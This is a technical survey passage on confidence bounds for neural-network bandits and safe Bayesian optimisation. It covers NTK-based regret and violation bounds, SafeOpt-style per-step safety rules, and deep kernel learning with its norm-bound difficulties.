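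The exponent comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. A kernel can be split into infinitely many orthogonal patterns, each with an eigenvalue that gives its variance in the model. T noisy measurements provide information about a pattern roughly when its eigenvalue is above 1/T, so γ_T is roughly the number of such patterns. For the ReLU NTK, the i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−d/(d−1)), so the count comes to T^((d−1)/d). The eigenvalues of the squared exponential kernel shrink so much faster that the count is only a power of ln T. Slower decay means there is more to learn, but Kassraie and Krause point out that it also makes the assumption that f belongs to the RKHS less restrictive, because the RKHS contains rougher functions.

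For d = 10 and T = 10,000, γ is about 4,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. With B = 2, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the model's noise setting matches the true noise, and β = 2 + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)) is about 91. An input with a mean of 0.2 then joins the safe set only when σ falls below 0.0022, which takes about 2,000 measurements at that input. With γ = 5, β would be 6 and nine measurements would be enough. The larger interval is still valid, so a large γ doesn't make the algorithm unsafe, but the algorithm stops making progress.

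The growth of β makes the standard regret bound too weak for the NTK when d ≥ 2. The proof bounds the regret by β_T times the sum of the standard deviations at the chosen inputs, and that sum is at most of order √(Tγ_T). Since β_T grows like √γ_T, the product is of order γ_T√T, which for the NTK is T^(3/2 − 1/d). This is linear in T at d = 2 and grows faster in every higher dimension. Linear regret means a constant average loss per round, so the bound no longer shows that the algorithm learns anything. Kassraie and Krause note that the published bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling also have the form γ_T√T.

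Their remedy is a known method called the Sup variant. The algorithm uses some rounds for random exploration and computes its intervals from those rounds alone. Given the inputs, the rewards in these rounds are independent, so the proof can use the simpler noise bound for a fixed list of inputs, with a union bound over actions and rounds. The noise part of β becomes √(2 ln(2TK/δ)). For T = 10,000 and K = 4, this is 5.3, compared with 89 under the standard formula. The regret bound drops to order √(Tγ_T), or T^((2d−1)/(2d)).

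That is T^0.75 for d = 2 and T^0.95 for d = 10. In ten dimensions, the bound on the average regret per round therefore shrinks like T^(−1/20), so halving it takes about a million times as many rounds. The bound for NN-UCB, the version that uses an actual network, also depends on the width m. It has an extra term that grows like T^(5/3) and shrinks like m^(−1/6), so m has to grow like T¹⁰ to keep that term constant.

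A safe algorithm could not simply copy the Sup variant, because it would have to draw its exploratory inputs from the safe set. The safe set depends on the values measured so far, so the independence that the Sup variant relies on would be lost.

The useless bound was due more to the proof than to the plain algorithm. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) proves sublinear regret for the standard upper-confidence algorithm whenever the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like a power of i. It matches λ to the kernel's smoothness, whereas most earlier work set λ to a small constant. The theorem assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions are all bounded by the same constant, which may not hold for the NTK in higher dimensions. If the result did apply to the NTK, the exponent would be (4d − 3)/(4d − 2), slightly worse than that of the Sup variant.

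| Power of T, without logarithmic factors | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain of the NTK | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Regret bound with the standard β | 1 | 1.4 |
| Regret bound of the Sup variant | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Regret bound of Whitehouse and colleagues, if it applied to the NTK | 0.83 | 0.97 |

### Regret bounds that are linear in the worst case

Zhou and colleagues' regret bound depends on an effective dimension, which is the log-determinant of the kernel matrix H over all TK action vectors, divided by a logarithm. They note that this dimension grows only logarithmically with T in several special cases. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) show in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that the bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling are at least linear in T in the worst case.

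Their argument considers each eigenvalue of H separately. A large eigenvalue increases the log-determinant. A small one increases the norm limit S, because S must be at least √(hᵀH⁻¹h) and the inverse turns small eigenvalues into large ones. If the vector of true rewards h has a component of at least some constant size along every eigenvector, each of the TK directions contributes through either the log-determinant or S, and the total is at least proportional to T. An adversary could fix such rewards before the first round.

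The assumption λ₀ > 0 also weakens the regret bound. If all the eigenvalues are at least 0.1 and λ = 1, each adds at least ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 to the log-determinant. With T = 10,000 and K = 4, there are 40,000 eigenvalues, so the log-determinant is at least 3,800. The regret bound contains √T times this number, which is at least 380,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1. In a fixed dimension, λ₀ cannot stay at 0.1 indefinitely, because the inputs crowd together as their number grows. But a smaller λ₀ requires a wider network, because the required width contains the factor 1/λ₀⁴.

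Deb and colleagues prove this about the bounds. They do not show that either algorithm really performs so badly.

Deb and colleagues also propose two algorithms, NeuSquareCB and NeuFastCB, that use no confidence intervals. The network predicts the loss of each action. Every action except the predicted best gets probability 1/(K + α · gap), where the gap is its predicted extra loss and α is a setting, and the predicted best action gets the rest. NeuSquareCB's regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithms, even if an adversary chooses the contexts, and the bound does not depend on the effective dimension. In experiments on six classification datasets, they made the classes that a model handled worst come up more often, and NeuFastCB had the lowest regret on all six. The proofs still assume a very wide network and λ₀ > 0.

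This reply is of little use for safe exploration. The algorithm has no σ to put into the safety rule, and it keeps trying actions that look bad. With K = 4 and α = 100, an action with a gap of 0.5 has a probability of 1.9 per cent in each round, so the algorithm would try it about 19 times in 1,000 rounds.

### Tests at practical widths

If the theorems were merely pessimistic, ordinary networks might still behave as the NTK predicts. Wenger and colleagues tested this in several ways.

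One test measured how much the gradients change. It used a stability condition from an existing theorem on natural gradient descent, a training method that takes curvature into account. Let J be the matrix of gradients at all training inputs, and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix. The condition requires J to change by at most √λ_min/6 for all parameters within a certain distance of the start.

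The easiest case, which the theorem covers, was a two-layer ReLU network with only its hidden weights trained, on 16 noisy values of a sine function. The eigenvalue λ_min rose sharply at a width of about 500, as expected, but the stability condition failed at every width up to 10 million. In theory the change in J shrinks like m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the width. Deeper networks also stayed well above the condition's limit. A ten-layer convolutional network on 400 images exceeded it by many orders of magnitude, and more data made the excess larger.

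This condition is for fast training and is not exactly the one in the confidence theorems. Wenger and colleagues also moved the parameters in random directions, which may be rougher than the path training takes. Still, the confidence proofs also depend on gradients that hardly change.

The bandit test bears more directly on confidence bounds. Wenger and colleagues turned six classification datasets, with 2 to 26 classes, into bandit problems. They ran NeuralUCB with the theoretical β, with constants from 0.01 to 10, and with a scale fitted to the data. The theoretical β ranked second to last overall and often did no better than random choice. Widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference.

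The formula for β explains both results. One of its terms corrects for the drift of the gradients. For a network with three weight layers and a width of 100, this term is about 3 × 10⁸ after 100 rounds, with λ = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the uncertainty alone determines which action scores highest, and the algorithm explores without using what it has learned. The term depends on the width m through m^(−1/6)√(ln m), which falls by only 17 per cent between 100 and 1,024 units. The term would fall below 1 only at a width of about 10⁵⁷.

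A constant of 0.01 gave the lowest regret, but Wenger and colleagues found it by trying several values, which someone running a single live experiment cannot do. Fitting the scale by marginal likelihood (the probability the model assigns to the observed data) came close to the best constant without such a search.

Neither choice produces a valid confidence multiplier. If σ were exactly right and the errors were normal, the mean plus or minus 0.01σ would contain the truth 0.8 per cent of the time. A bandit can tolerate this because exploring too little only loses some reward. In the safety rule, a β of 0.01 would amount to trusting the mean. The marginal likelihood gives a more sensible scale, but estimating it uses the same data the interval is supposed to cover, which breaks the fixed-kernel premise.

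Wenger and colleagues limit their claim to architectures in current use, with the initial weights scaled either as in NTK theory or by the default in the software library PyTorch. They say that wider networks with another scaling may well have a good theory. They object to using the kernel regime to explain why neural bandits work when they do, but they don't claim that neural bandits perform badly in every setting.

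A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to its NTK. The prediction errors of the two did not change together, and a GP kernel that does not account for training gave almost the same errors as the NTK. They conclude that the equivalence between trained networks and NTK regression does not hold well in practice. Their test concerns the mean prediction, the part of the GP that training is supposed to supply.

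### Lazy training or learned features

In the two-layer example with ten-dimensional inputs and 1,000 hidden units, a typical parameter moved by 0.007 when the output rose by 1. A hidden unit's weight vector has a length of about 3.2, so it turned by about 0.4 degrees. After training, the unit therefore responds to almost the same inputs as it did at its random initialization. If someone could train a network wide enough for the theorems, with a width of 4 × 10²⁵, each parameter would move by less than 10⁻¹³, too little to change the single-precision numbers that often store network weights.

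Such a network cannot learn which aspects of the input matter. For example, the function h(x) = (aᵀx)² depends on x only through its component along an unknown unit vector a. The NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between inputs, so it treats all directions alike, and regression with it has to estimate a general quadratic function, which has 55 coefficients in 10 dimensions and 5,050 in 100. Once a network has turned its hidden units towards a, the input is reduced to the single number aᵀx, and a few more measurements are enough to estimate h.

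*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) disputes the usual conclusion that hidden units' activations stay the same in an infinitely wide lazy network. However, the confidence bound depends on the kernel staying constant, whether or not the activations do.

The premises of the kernel guarantee show where the conflict lies:

- Fixed kernel: lazy training keeps the kernel where it started. If the features adapt, the kernel depends on the measured values, and so does σ.
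- Membership and norm bound: a lazy network has to represent the safety function with random features, and the norm may be large. Good learned features could make it small, but the user would need a bound on the norm before knowing the kernel.
- Noise: the assumption is the same in both cases.
- Computed multiplier: under lazy training the corrections for finite width vanish and the kernel formula remains. Otherwise they can swamp everything else in β, as they did on the bandit benchmarks.

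The less the network learns, the easier it is to get a fixed kernel and a computable multiplier, but a small norm may require learning. NeuralUCB's advantage over its fixed-gradient variant is consistent with this, because that advantage came from movement that the proof has to treat as an error. Zhou and colleagues left an analysis beyond the NTK to future work.

In the lazy regime, the network also has few advantages over a GP that uses the NTK formula directly. That GP has a fixed kernel and no width condition. Training a network avoids solving a linear system with one row per measurement, which matters for large datasets. But a typical safe-exploration experiment has only a few hundred measurements, and a computer solves a system of that size in a fraction of a second.

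The main reply is that laziness comes from the choice of scaling, not from width itself. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu described a different scaling of initial weights and learning rates, the μ-parametrisation, under which even an infinitely wide network learns features. The two-layer example shows how this can happen. Dividing the output sum by m, instead of by √(m/2) as in the NTK scaling, shortens the gradient from about 1.4 to about 1/√m. To raise the output by 1, the weights must then move a total distance of about √m, which is about 1 for each hidden unit at any width. Each unit changes direction noticeably, so the kernel changes too.

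Wide networks can learn features under the μ-parametrisation, but this doesn't restore the confidence bound. The kernel still depends on the data at infinite width, unlike under the NTK scaling, so making the network wider does not bring it closer to a fixed kernel.

Researchers have developed practical methods without such a theorem. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) trains networks in the μ-parametrisation, freezes them and runs GP inference on their features. It tests the resulting uncertainty empirically on regression tasks, a bandit problem and images unlike the training data. The bounds in *Neural Logistic Bandits* and *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* still depend on the NTK. It is unclear whether anyone has proved a comparable confidence bound for networks that learn features at infinite width. Such a proof would have to cover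 a kernel that itself depends on the same measurements.

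## Low regret, bounded violation and never violating a constraint

Most theorems about neural bandits bound the regret, which is not a statement about safety. Papers on optimisation with unknown constraints make one or more of three promises:

- Low regret: the total performance lost, compared with always using the best input that meets the constraint, grows more slowly than the number of trials T.
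- Bounded violation: the total amount by which trials fall short of the safety threshold grows more slowly than T. A trial that meets the constraint adds zero.
- Per-step safety: with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial falls short of the threshold at all.

SafeOpt's safety guarantee applies to every step. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, likewise defines safe Bayesian optimisation as optimisation with no constraint violation in any iteration.

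### Three runs of 10,000 trials

Suppose someone tunes a robot's controller, and each trial gives a performance score and a safety margin that must be at least 0. The best safe setting scores 0.8. An unsafe setting scores 0.9 but has a margin of −0.5. The cautious setting they start with scores 0.5.

| Settings used in 10,000 trials | Regret | Total violation | Unsafe trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless setting every time | −1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
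| Reckless setting 200 times, best safe setting otherwise | −20 | 100 | 200 |
| Starting setting every time | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The run that is unsafe in every trial has the lowest regret, because the unsafe setting outperforms every safe one. The run that is never unsafe has regret that grows in proportion to T. So neither low regret nor per-step safety implies the other.

In the middle row, the total violation of 100 after 10,000 trials is exactly √T. If it keeps growing like √T, it reaches 1,000 after a million trials, which is 2,000 unsafe trials at a margin of −0.5 each. The share of unsafe trials falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but their number rises from 200 to 2,000. After 100 trials, about as many as a robot experiment can often run, a total of √T allows 20 unsafe trials, or one in five. A total of 100 after 10,000 trials would also allow every trial to miss the threshold by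 0.01.

Some theorems bound only the sum of the margins, which is a still weaker guarantee because safe trials can offset unsafe ones. If the 9,800 safe trials in the middle row each have a margin of 0.1, the sum is +880 despite the 200 unsafe trials.

Whether bounded violation is good enough depends on how much harm each violation does. A few hundred violations may be acceptable if each is a training run that exceeds a memory limit and wastes some computing time, but not if each one breaks the robot. However, *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* (2022) notes that algorithms with hard safety constraints, which must hold at every step, may get stuck at a local optimum because they aren't allowed to cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one.

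### Wide networks for unknown constraints

Phan-Trong, Tran-The and Gupta first used NTK theory for optimisation without constraints, in their algorithm *NeuralBO* (2023). It chooses inputs by the same kind of random draws as Neural Thompson Sampling and has a sublinear regret bound. Phan Trong, Tran and Gupta later extended the approach to unknown constraints in *Black-box Optimization with Unknown Constraints via Overparameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

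The newer algorithm models the objective and the constraints with wide networks. In each round, it uses confidence limits on the constraints to define a region it treats as feasible, then picks the input in that region with the highest expected improvement. Expected improvement is the average amount, under the model, by which an input beats the best value so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

Whether a point counts as feasible depends on a lower confidence limit. Whether this rule resembles SafeOpt's depends on how the constraint is written. If the safety margin must be at least 0, a lower limit above 0 means that even the pessimistic estimate is safe. Many papers on constrained optimisation instead constrain a quantity to be at most 0, in which case a lower limit below 0 means only that the optimistic estimate is feasible.

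With β = 2.42, the earlier input, which has a mean margin of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, has an interval from −0.28 to 0.68. A cautious rule rejects it and an optimistic rule accepts it. The optimistic rule would even accept an input with a mean margin of −0.4 and the same standard deviation, because its upper limit is 0.08.

Judging by their theorem, Phan Trong and colleagues use the optimistic rule. They prove that the maximum information gain bounds both the cumulative regret and the constraint violation, whereas a cautious rule with valid intervals would have no violation to bound. They write that their approach "guarantees constraint feasibility", but they prove only that the violation is bounded.

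An optimistic rule can keep the total violation small because each mistake is informative. If the algorithm accepts x, the upper limit of the interval for the margin is at least 0. The interval is 2βσ(x) wide, so if it contains the true margin, that margin is at least −2βσ(x). The algorithm can therefore violate the constraint by a lot only where σ is large, and measuring there reduces σ. The same argument that bounds regret shows that 2βσ summed over all trials is of order β_T√(Tγ_T). The bound on a single violation is loosest in regions the algorithm has never visited, where with σ = 1 and β = 2.42 one trial could violate the constraint by up to 4.84.

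For the squared exponential kernel, this total grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, but for a wide ReLU network it may not be sublinear. Phan Trong and colleagues describe their bounds as equivalent to those of GP-based methods, which usually have the form γ_T√T, where γ_T is the information gain. If γ_T is set to the known upper bound for the NTK, γ_T√T grows at least as fast as T in two or more dimensions. Such a bound would allow the average violation per trial to stay constant, unless the problem's actual information gain is much smaller than the worst case.

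Phan Trong and colleagues report that their method outperforms recent methods on synthetic and real-world benchmarks. The applications they name include hyperparameter tuning, drug discovery and safe control in robotics, but their theorem does not rule out a robot crashing on the first trial.

### A SafeOpt rule built on the NTK

Turning the optimistic rule into a cautious one takes only a change of sign. Let f(x; θ) now be a wide network trained on measurements of the safety margin. The algorithm may try x if

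f(x; θ_{t−1}) − β_t σ̂_{t−1}(x) − ε ≥ 0.

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation computed from the gradients at the initial parameters, scaled like a GP's σ, and ε covers the gap between the trained network and exact kernel regression. The user needs four things for this rule to give per-step safety.

One is a number S, an upper bound on the NTK norm of the safety function. Each additional safety function needs its own bound. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) also lists a norm bound among the inputs of its SafeOpt-type algorithm. NeuralBO takes a norm bound for its objective, but there a wrong value can only make the search worse.

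The user also needs a safe starting set. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also assumes one for SafeOpt. Before there is any data, a network built to output zero predicts a margin of 0 everywhere. With the two-layer ReLU kernel, σ is √2 at every input, so for S = 2 the lower limit is at most −2.83 and the rule accepts no inputs.

With one seed input, the rule can accept only a small part of the space. Suppose repeated measurements have established a margin of 0.5 at the seed. Ignoring noise and finite width, the lower limit is 0.03 at an input 4 degrees away and −0.04 at 5 degrees, so the rule accepts the nearer input and rejects the other. Near a measured input, this kernel's σ grows roughly as the square root of the angle. Halving the step therefore reduces σ by only about 30 per cent, whereas with the squared exponential kernel it would halve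 σ.

The user must also choose the network width m before the run. The conditions on m contain high powers of the number of trials T, so a network wide enough for 100 trials may be too narrow for 200. With an ordinary GP and the multiplier that Fiedler and colleagues recovered, the user can keep running trials, because that bound holds for every t. The failure probability must also cover an unlucky draw of the network's initial parameters. Unlike an unlucky measurement, this does not average out over later trials.

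Finally, the interval must hold for inputs that the algorithm chose because of earlier measurements.

### Why adaptive choices break the simpler bounds

SafeOpt measures the most uncertain input across two groups of safe inputs, those that could be the best and those whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. It updates both groups after every measurement (*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2026), so noise in one reading can change which inputs it measures next.

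The theorem by Salgia and colleagues excludes this, because it assumes that the measured inputs are independent of the noise. In kernel regression, the noise shifts a prediction by a weighted sum of the noise terms, and the weights depend only on the inputs. If the inputs are fixed beforehand, the weights are constants and the sum has mean zero, but it may not when the inputs, and therefore the weights, depend on the noise.

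Suppose the true margin at some input is 0.3, and each reading is 0.4 or 0.2 with equal probability. A learner moves on if the first reading is 0.4. If it is 0.2, the learner takes a second reading and uses the average. Its final estimate is 0.4 half of the time, 0.3 a quarter of the time and 0.2 a quarter of the time. The average estimate is therefore 0.325, which is too high even though each reading is unbiased. In the runs with only one reading, the error is always +0.1, but a proof that treats the list of inputs as fixed would assume an average error of zero in those runs.

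This bias goes in the dangerous direction for safe exploration, because the learner moves outwards exactly when a reading was too favourable.

The bounds behind NeuralUCB and SafeOpt avoid the problem with a weaker requirement, that each noise term have mean zero given everything before it. This remains true when the algorithm picks each input before receiving the reading. The weaker requirement adds a log-determinant to β, which made the noise part of the multiplier about 17 times as large in the earlier ten-dimensional example.

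The Sup variant avoids this penalty through random exploration, but a safe learner can explore only within its safe set, which depends on earlier noise.

Working in phases could restore the independence. The learner would freeze its safe set at the start of each phase and choose inputs within it by σ alone. Since σ does not depend on the readings, the phase's list of inputs would be fixed given the earlier phases. At the end of the phase, the learner would compute new intervals from that phase's data only. It would have to measure some inputs again in every phase, and the finite-width errors would remain.

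### Proofs up to late 2026

A limited search of papers up to late 2026 found no proof of per-step safety for a network trained in the NTK regime. SafeOpt's guarantee holds for any valid kernel, so it already covers a GP that uses the infinite-width NTK, provided the safety function lies in that kernel's RKHS and the user knows a bound on the function's norm. The only missing step is from that GP to the trained network.

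Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, come close in wording. They slow down learning until the NTK predicts how an update changes a policy network, then calculate the returns that would make the network satisfy given constraints at chosen states. The user supplies these constraints, so the method does not have to learn from noisy trials which actions are safe. They tested it on simulated pole balancing and spacecraft landing.

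A guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ does exist for another kind of neural model. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves one for a controller whose true output is linear in the model's state, with unknown weights. The uncertainty is therefore in the output weights, as in a Bayesian last layer, and the proof does not involve the NTK. Other researchers have replaced the GP in SafeOpt to save computing time. According to *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), recent work uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements that involves no neural network.

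The clearest statement of the missing step is in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*. Its NTK algorithm retrains the whole network after every round but measures uncertainty with the gradients at the initial parameters. Three error tolerances connect the trained network to kernel regression:

- the part of the network's output that the linear approximation leaves out;
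- the difference between the best parameters for the real training loss and those for the linearised loss;
- the error that remains because training stops after a set number of steps.

The paper assumes that all three tolerances hold throughout the run, except with a small probability that it adds to the total failure probability. It says the result is "not an end-to-end finite-width theorem" until someone derives the tolerances from the architecture, width and learning rate.

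In each round the algorithm selects the two plausible actions whose gradient features differ most, then tosses a coin to choose between them. The pair is fixed before the toss and the reward, so the proof can use the kind of noise bound that NeuralUCB uses, even though the algorithm's choices are adaptive. A safe version would need both actions to be in the safe set.

The tolerances affect safety differently from regret. In the paper's regret bound, a combined tolerance of 0.01 adds 0.03 per round, or 300 over 10,000 rounds, so the tolerance must shrink as T grows for the bound to be sublinear. A safety rule could use a constant tolerance of 0.01, which would slightly reduce every lower limit. But that tolerance would have to be correct, because if the true gap were 0.1, the rule could certify inputs with a margin as low as −0.09.

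The same algorithm also has a spending limit, which it never violates. Before each choice it removes every action that costs more than the remaining budget, and not spending is always an option. This works even if all the confidence intervals are wrong, because the costs are known in advance. When the safety function is unknown, the check has to rely on the confidence interval, and therefore on the three assumed tolerances.

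## Deep kernels and the norm bound that changes with the features

In a deep kernel model, a network computes features and a GP makes predictions from them, so there is no gap between a trained network and kernel regression that needs an assumed tolerance. The formulas for μ, σ and β apply at any network width, and the features can adapt to the task. The difficulty is instead the norm bound B, because the norm of the safety function now depends on what the network has learned.

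### A standard kernel on learned features

Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, start from a base kernel k₀, such as the squared exponential, and apply it to the outputs of a network φ:

k(x, x′) = k₀(φ(x), φ(x′))

The result is a valid kernel for any φ. A slightly brighter image can now have a kernel value near 1 with the original, while an image with a small new obstacle has a value near 0, provided the network has learned to treat the two changes differently.

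There are two common ways to train φ. Wilson and colleagues train the network weights and the base kernel's parameters jointly, by maximising the marginal likelihood of the measurements. Apart from constants, its logarithm is

−½ [yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y + ln det(K + λI)]

The first term favours kernels that fit the measurements well, and the log-determinant penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. The gradient passes through the kernel matrix K into the network by the chain rule. *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (2016) extends joint training to classification.

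Learned features can make a GP much more accurate. On a dataset of 53,500 examples with 385 input variables, Wilson and colleagues report a typical test error of 7.13 for a GP with the squared exponential kernel, 0.41 for a network alone and 0.36 for a GP with the same kernel on learned features. The networks in these regression tests reduced every input to two numbers.

The alternative is to train the network first, as an ordinary predictor of the outcome, and then freeze it, which leaves only the few parameters of the base kernel to fit. The assumption of a fixed kernel holds if all this fitting uses data other than the measurements the bound applies to. It fails if the network and base kernel are trained jointly on those measurements. The norm bound is a problem in both cases.

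### Which functions a deep kernel can represent

The RKHS of a deep kernel consists of all functions f(x) = g(φ(x)) with g in the RKHS of the base kernel. Several functions g can give the same f, because f depends only on the values of g at features that φ produces. The norm of f is the smallest norm of any such g.

This follows from a general result that Zhang and Zhao (2011) recall in *On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. If a kernel is the inner product of feature vectors Φ(x) and Φ(x′), every function in its RKHS is the inner product of Φ(x) with some fixed vector u. The function's norm is the length of u's projection onto the span of the feature vectors. For a deep kernel, Φ(x) is the function k₀(φ(x), ·), u is the function g, and their inner product is g(φ(x)). *Vector valued reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces and universality* (2008) covers kernels composed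 with a map more generally.

Suppose that φ(a) = φ(b) for two different inputs a and b. Every function in the RKHS then has the same value at both. If the true safety function is 0.5 at a and −0.5 at b, it lies outside the RKHS, and no finite B is large enough. For SafeOpt with the squared exponential kernel, working on a finite set of inputs ensured that the safety function was in the RKHS, because that kernel distinguishes any two different inputs. A deep kernel may not, so working on a finite set does not help here.

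The GP also treats every measurement at a as a measurement at b. This example uses B = 2, noise of size R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the multiplier that Fiedler and colleagues recovered. After two readings of 0.5 at a, the mean at b is 0.50, σ is 0.07 and β is 5.36. The lower limit at b is 0.12, so the safety rule certifies b, whose true value is −0.5. Further measurements at a only reduce σ at b.

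A continuous φ must merge some inputs if it has fewer output dimensions than input dimensions. For example, no continuous map from 385 dimensions to two keeps all inputs apart. Merging does no harm if the merged inputs have the same true value, but the guarantee requires this of every merged pair, including pairs the algorithm has never measured.

### Two inputs that nearly merge

Networks rarely give two inputs exactly the same features, so the true function may remain inside the space. Its norm can still become very large. Ikeda, Ishikawa and Sawano (2019), in *Composition operators on reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces with analytic positive definite functions*, use a standard inequality that limits how much any g in an RKHS can differ between two points z and z′:

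|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ ‖g‖ √(k₀(z, z) + k₀(z′, z′) − 2k₀(z, z′))

For the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 and k₀(z, z) = 1, the square root is √(2 − 2exp(−s²/2)), where s is the distance between the features. For small s this is almost exactly s, so a function whose values at a and b differ by 1 has a norm of at least about 1/s.

The table below shows this for true values of 0.5 at a and −0.5 at b. It also shows the prediction at b from a model with B = 2 after one noise-free measurement at a, with the mean minus Bσ as the lower limit.

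| Feature distance | Kernel value | Smallest possible norm | σ at b | Lower limit at b with B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 1.00 | −1.99 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.13 | 0.80 | −1.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 10.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | none is finite | 0 | 0.50 |

At a feature distance of 1, B = 2 can be a valid bound, and the model rejects b. If retraining moves the two features to a distance of 0.1, σ at b falls to an eighth of its earlier value while the norm rises about ninefold. A user who keeps B = 2 gets a much narrower interval that no longer contains the true value. With a valid B of at least 10, the interval would reach down to −0.5 and the model would still reject b.

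Good features lower the minimum norm. If a and b are only 0.1 apart as raw inputs, the function's norm under the plain squared exponential kernel must be at least 10. A network that moves them to a distance of 1 reduces this minimum to 1.13.

### Deep kernels in control synthesis

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, avoid needing the norm bound B by assuming instead that the unknown dynamics f are a random draw from the model's GP, so the intervals come directly from σ. They consider systems whose next state is f(state, action) plus Gaussian noise, and look for a control strategy that satisfies a specification such as "reach the goal and never touch the obstacle".

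Their method divides the state space into cells. For each action and each pair of cells, it computes lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from the first to the second, taking the GP's uncertainty into account. It then searches for the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of success. A theorem states that the real probability lies between the computed limits if the assumption about f holds.

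The network is a pre-trained predictor with frozen weights. For a five-dimensional car model, it was trained on 50,000 samples per action, while the GP on top used 250. With the same 250 points, replacing a plain squared exponential kernel with the deep kernel reduced the largest error of the GP mean over 100,000 test points from 0.75 to 0.13, and the largest standard deviation from 0.78 to 0.18.

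Reed and colleagues also tried using a network for the mean and a plain GP only for the remaining error. The largest error was 0.29, but the largest standard deviation stayed at 0.78, so the smaller standard deviation came from the deep kernel rather than from better predictions alone.

In a test where a three-dimensional car model had to overtake a parked car, the deep kernel's smaller uncertainty let the method certify a success probability of at least 0.95 on 43 per cent of the state space, against 37 per cent with the plain GP. The first pass took about 7 hours with the deep kernel and 81 with the plain GP. Simulations from selected starting regions agreed with the computed limits.

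It did not always work. For one of the four actions in a two-dimensional system, only 21 per cent of predictions were within two standard deviations of the truth, when about 95 per cent should be if the model is correct. Adding a layer or changing the training settings raised this figure above 95 per cent. Reed and colleagues could find and fix the problem because they knew the true dynamics of their test system. An engineer with an unknown system would need held-out measurements to detect it, and in safe exploration those could come only from inputs already considered safe.

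Assuming that the function is a random draw from the GP doesn't avoid the problem of merged inputs either. Every draw from a deep-kernel GP has the same value at merged inputs. If two inputs are 0.1 apart in feature space, the difference between their function values has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a true difference of 1 would be a ten-standard-deviation event. In practice, the assumption therefore excludes the same functions as a small B.

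### Error bounds for bounded noise

In their later paper on bounded noise, Reed and colleagues return to the norm bound. They consider a dataset collected in advance, with independent zero-mean noise between −R and R. The GP mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with a list of weights w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). For each input x separately, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(B² − c) + R‖w(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ))

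As in Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound, one term covers the error without noise and the other covers the noise. Here c is a lower bound on the part of the squared norm that the measurements already account for, computed by a small optimisation over all possible noise values. The noise term comes from Hoeffding's inequality for sums of bounded random variables. A deterministic version replaces this term with R times the sum of the absolute weights and holds for every input with certainty.

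Averaging makes the probabilistic version much tighter than the deterministic one. If the prediction is the plain average of 100 measurements with R = 0.1, the noise term is 0.1 in the deterministic version and 0.027 in the probabilistic version at δ = 0.05.

Reed and colleagues tested the bounds on four simulated systems. For the simplest, a linear function of two variables, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units on 1,000 samples and gave the GP 100 points. For the five-dimensional car, they trained the network on 10,000 samples and gave the GP 250 points. The table gives averages over 10,000 test points, with errors and bounds summed over all outputs, δ = 0.05 and √λ = R/5.

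| System | True error, plain kernel | True error, deep kernel | Probabilistic bound, plain | Probabilistic bound, deep | Deterministic bound, plain | Deterministic bound, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D linear | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2D non-linear | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| 3D car | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.12 | 1.96 | 0.44 |
| 5D car | 0.51 | 0.06 | 5.60 | 0.46 | 10.33 | 1.48 |

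For the 5D car, the true error fell by a factor of more than 8 and the probabilistic bound by a factor of 12. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound also fell, from 22.63 to 6.82, but stayed far larger than the probabilistic bound because it allows more general noise and adaptive choices of inputs.

The deep-kernel bounds still exceed the average error by a factor of 4 to 8. This factor was about 10 with the plain kernel, so the safety margin shrank in all four systems, as one would expect when σ falls and B stays the same.

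The comparison also has two weaknesses. The deep kernel used thousands of samples that the plain GP did not, so some of the improvement comes from more data. Reed and colleagues also chose the size of each network by checking when the error bounds remained valid, which partly explains the good coverage.

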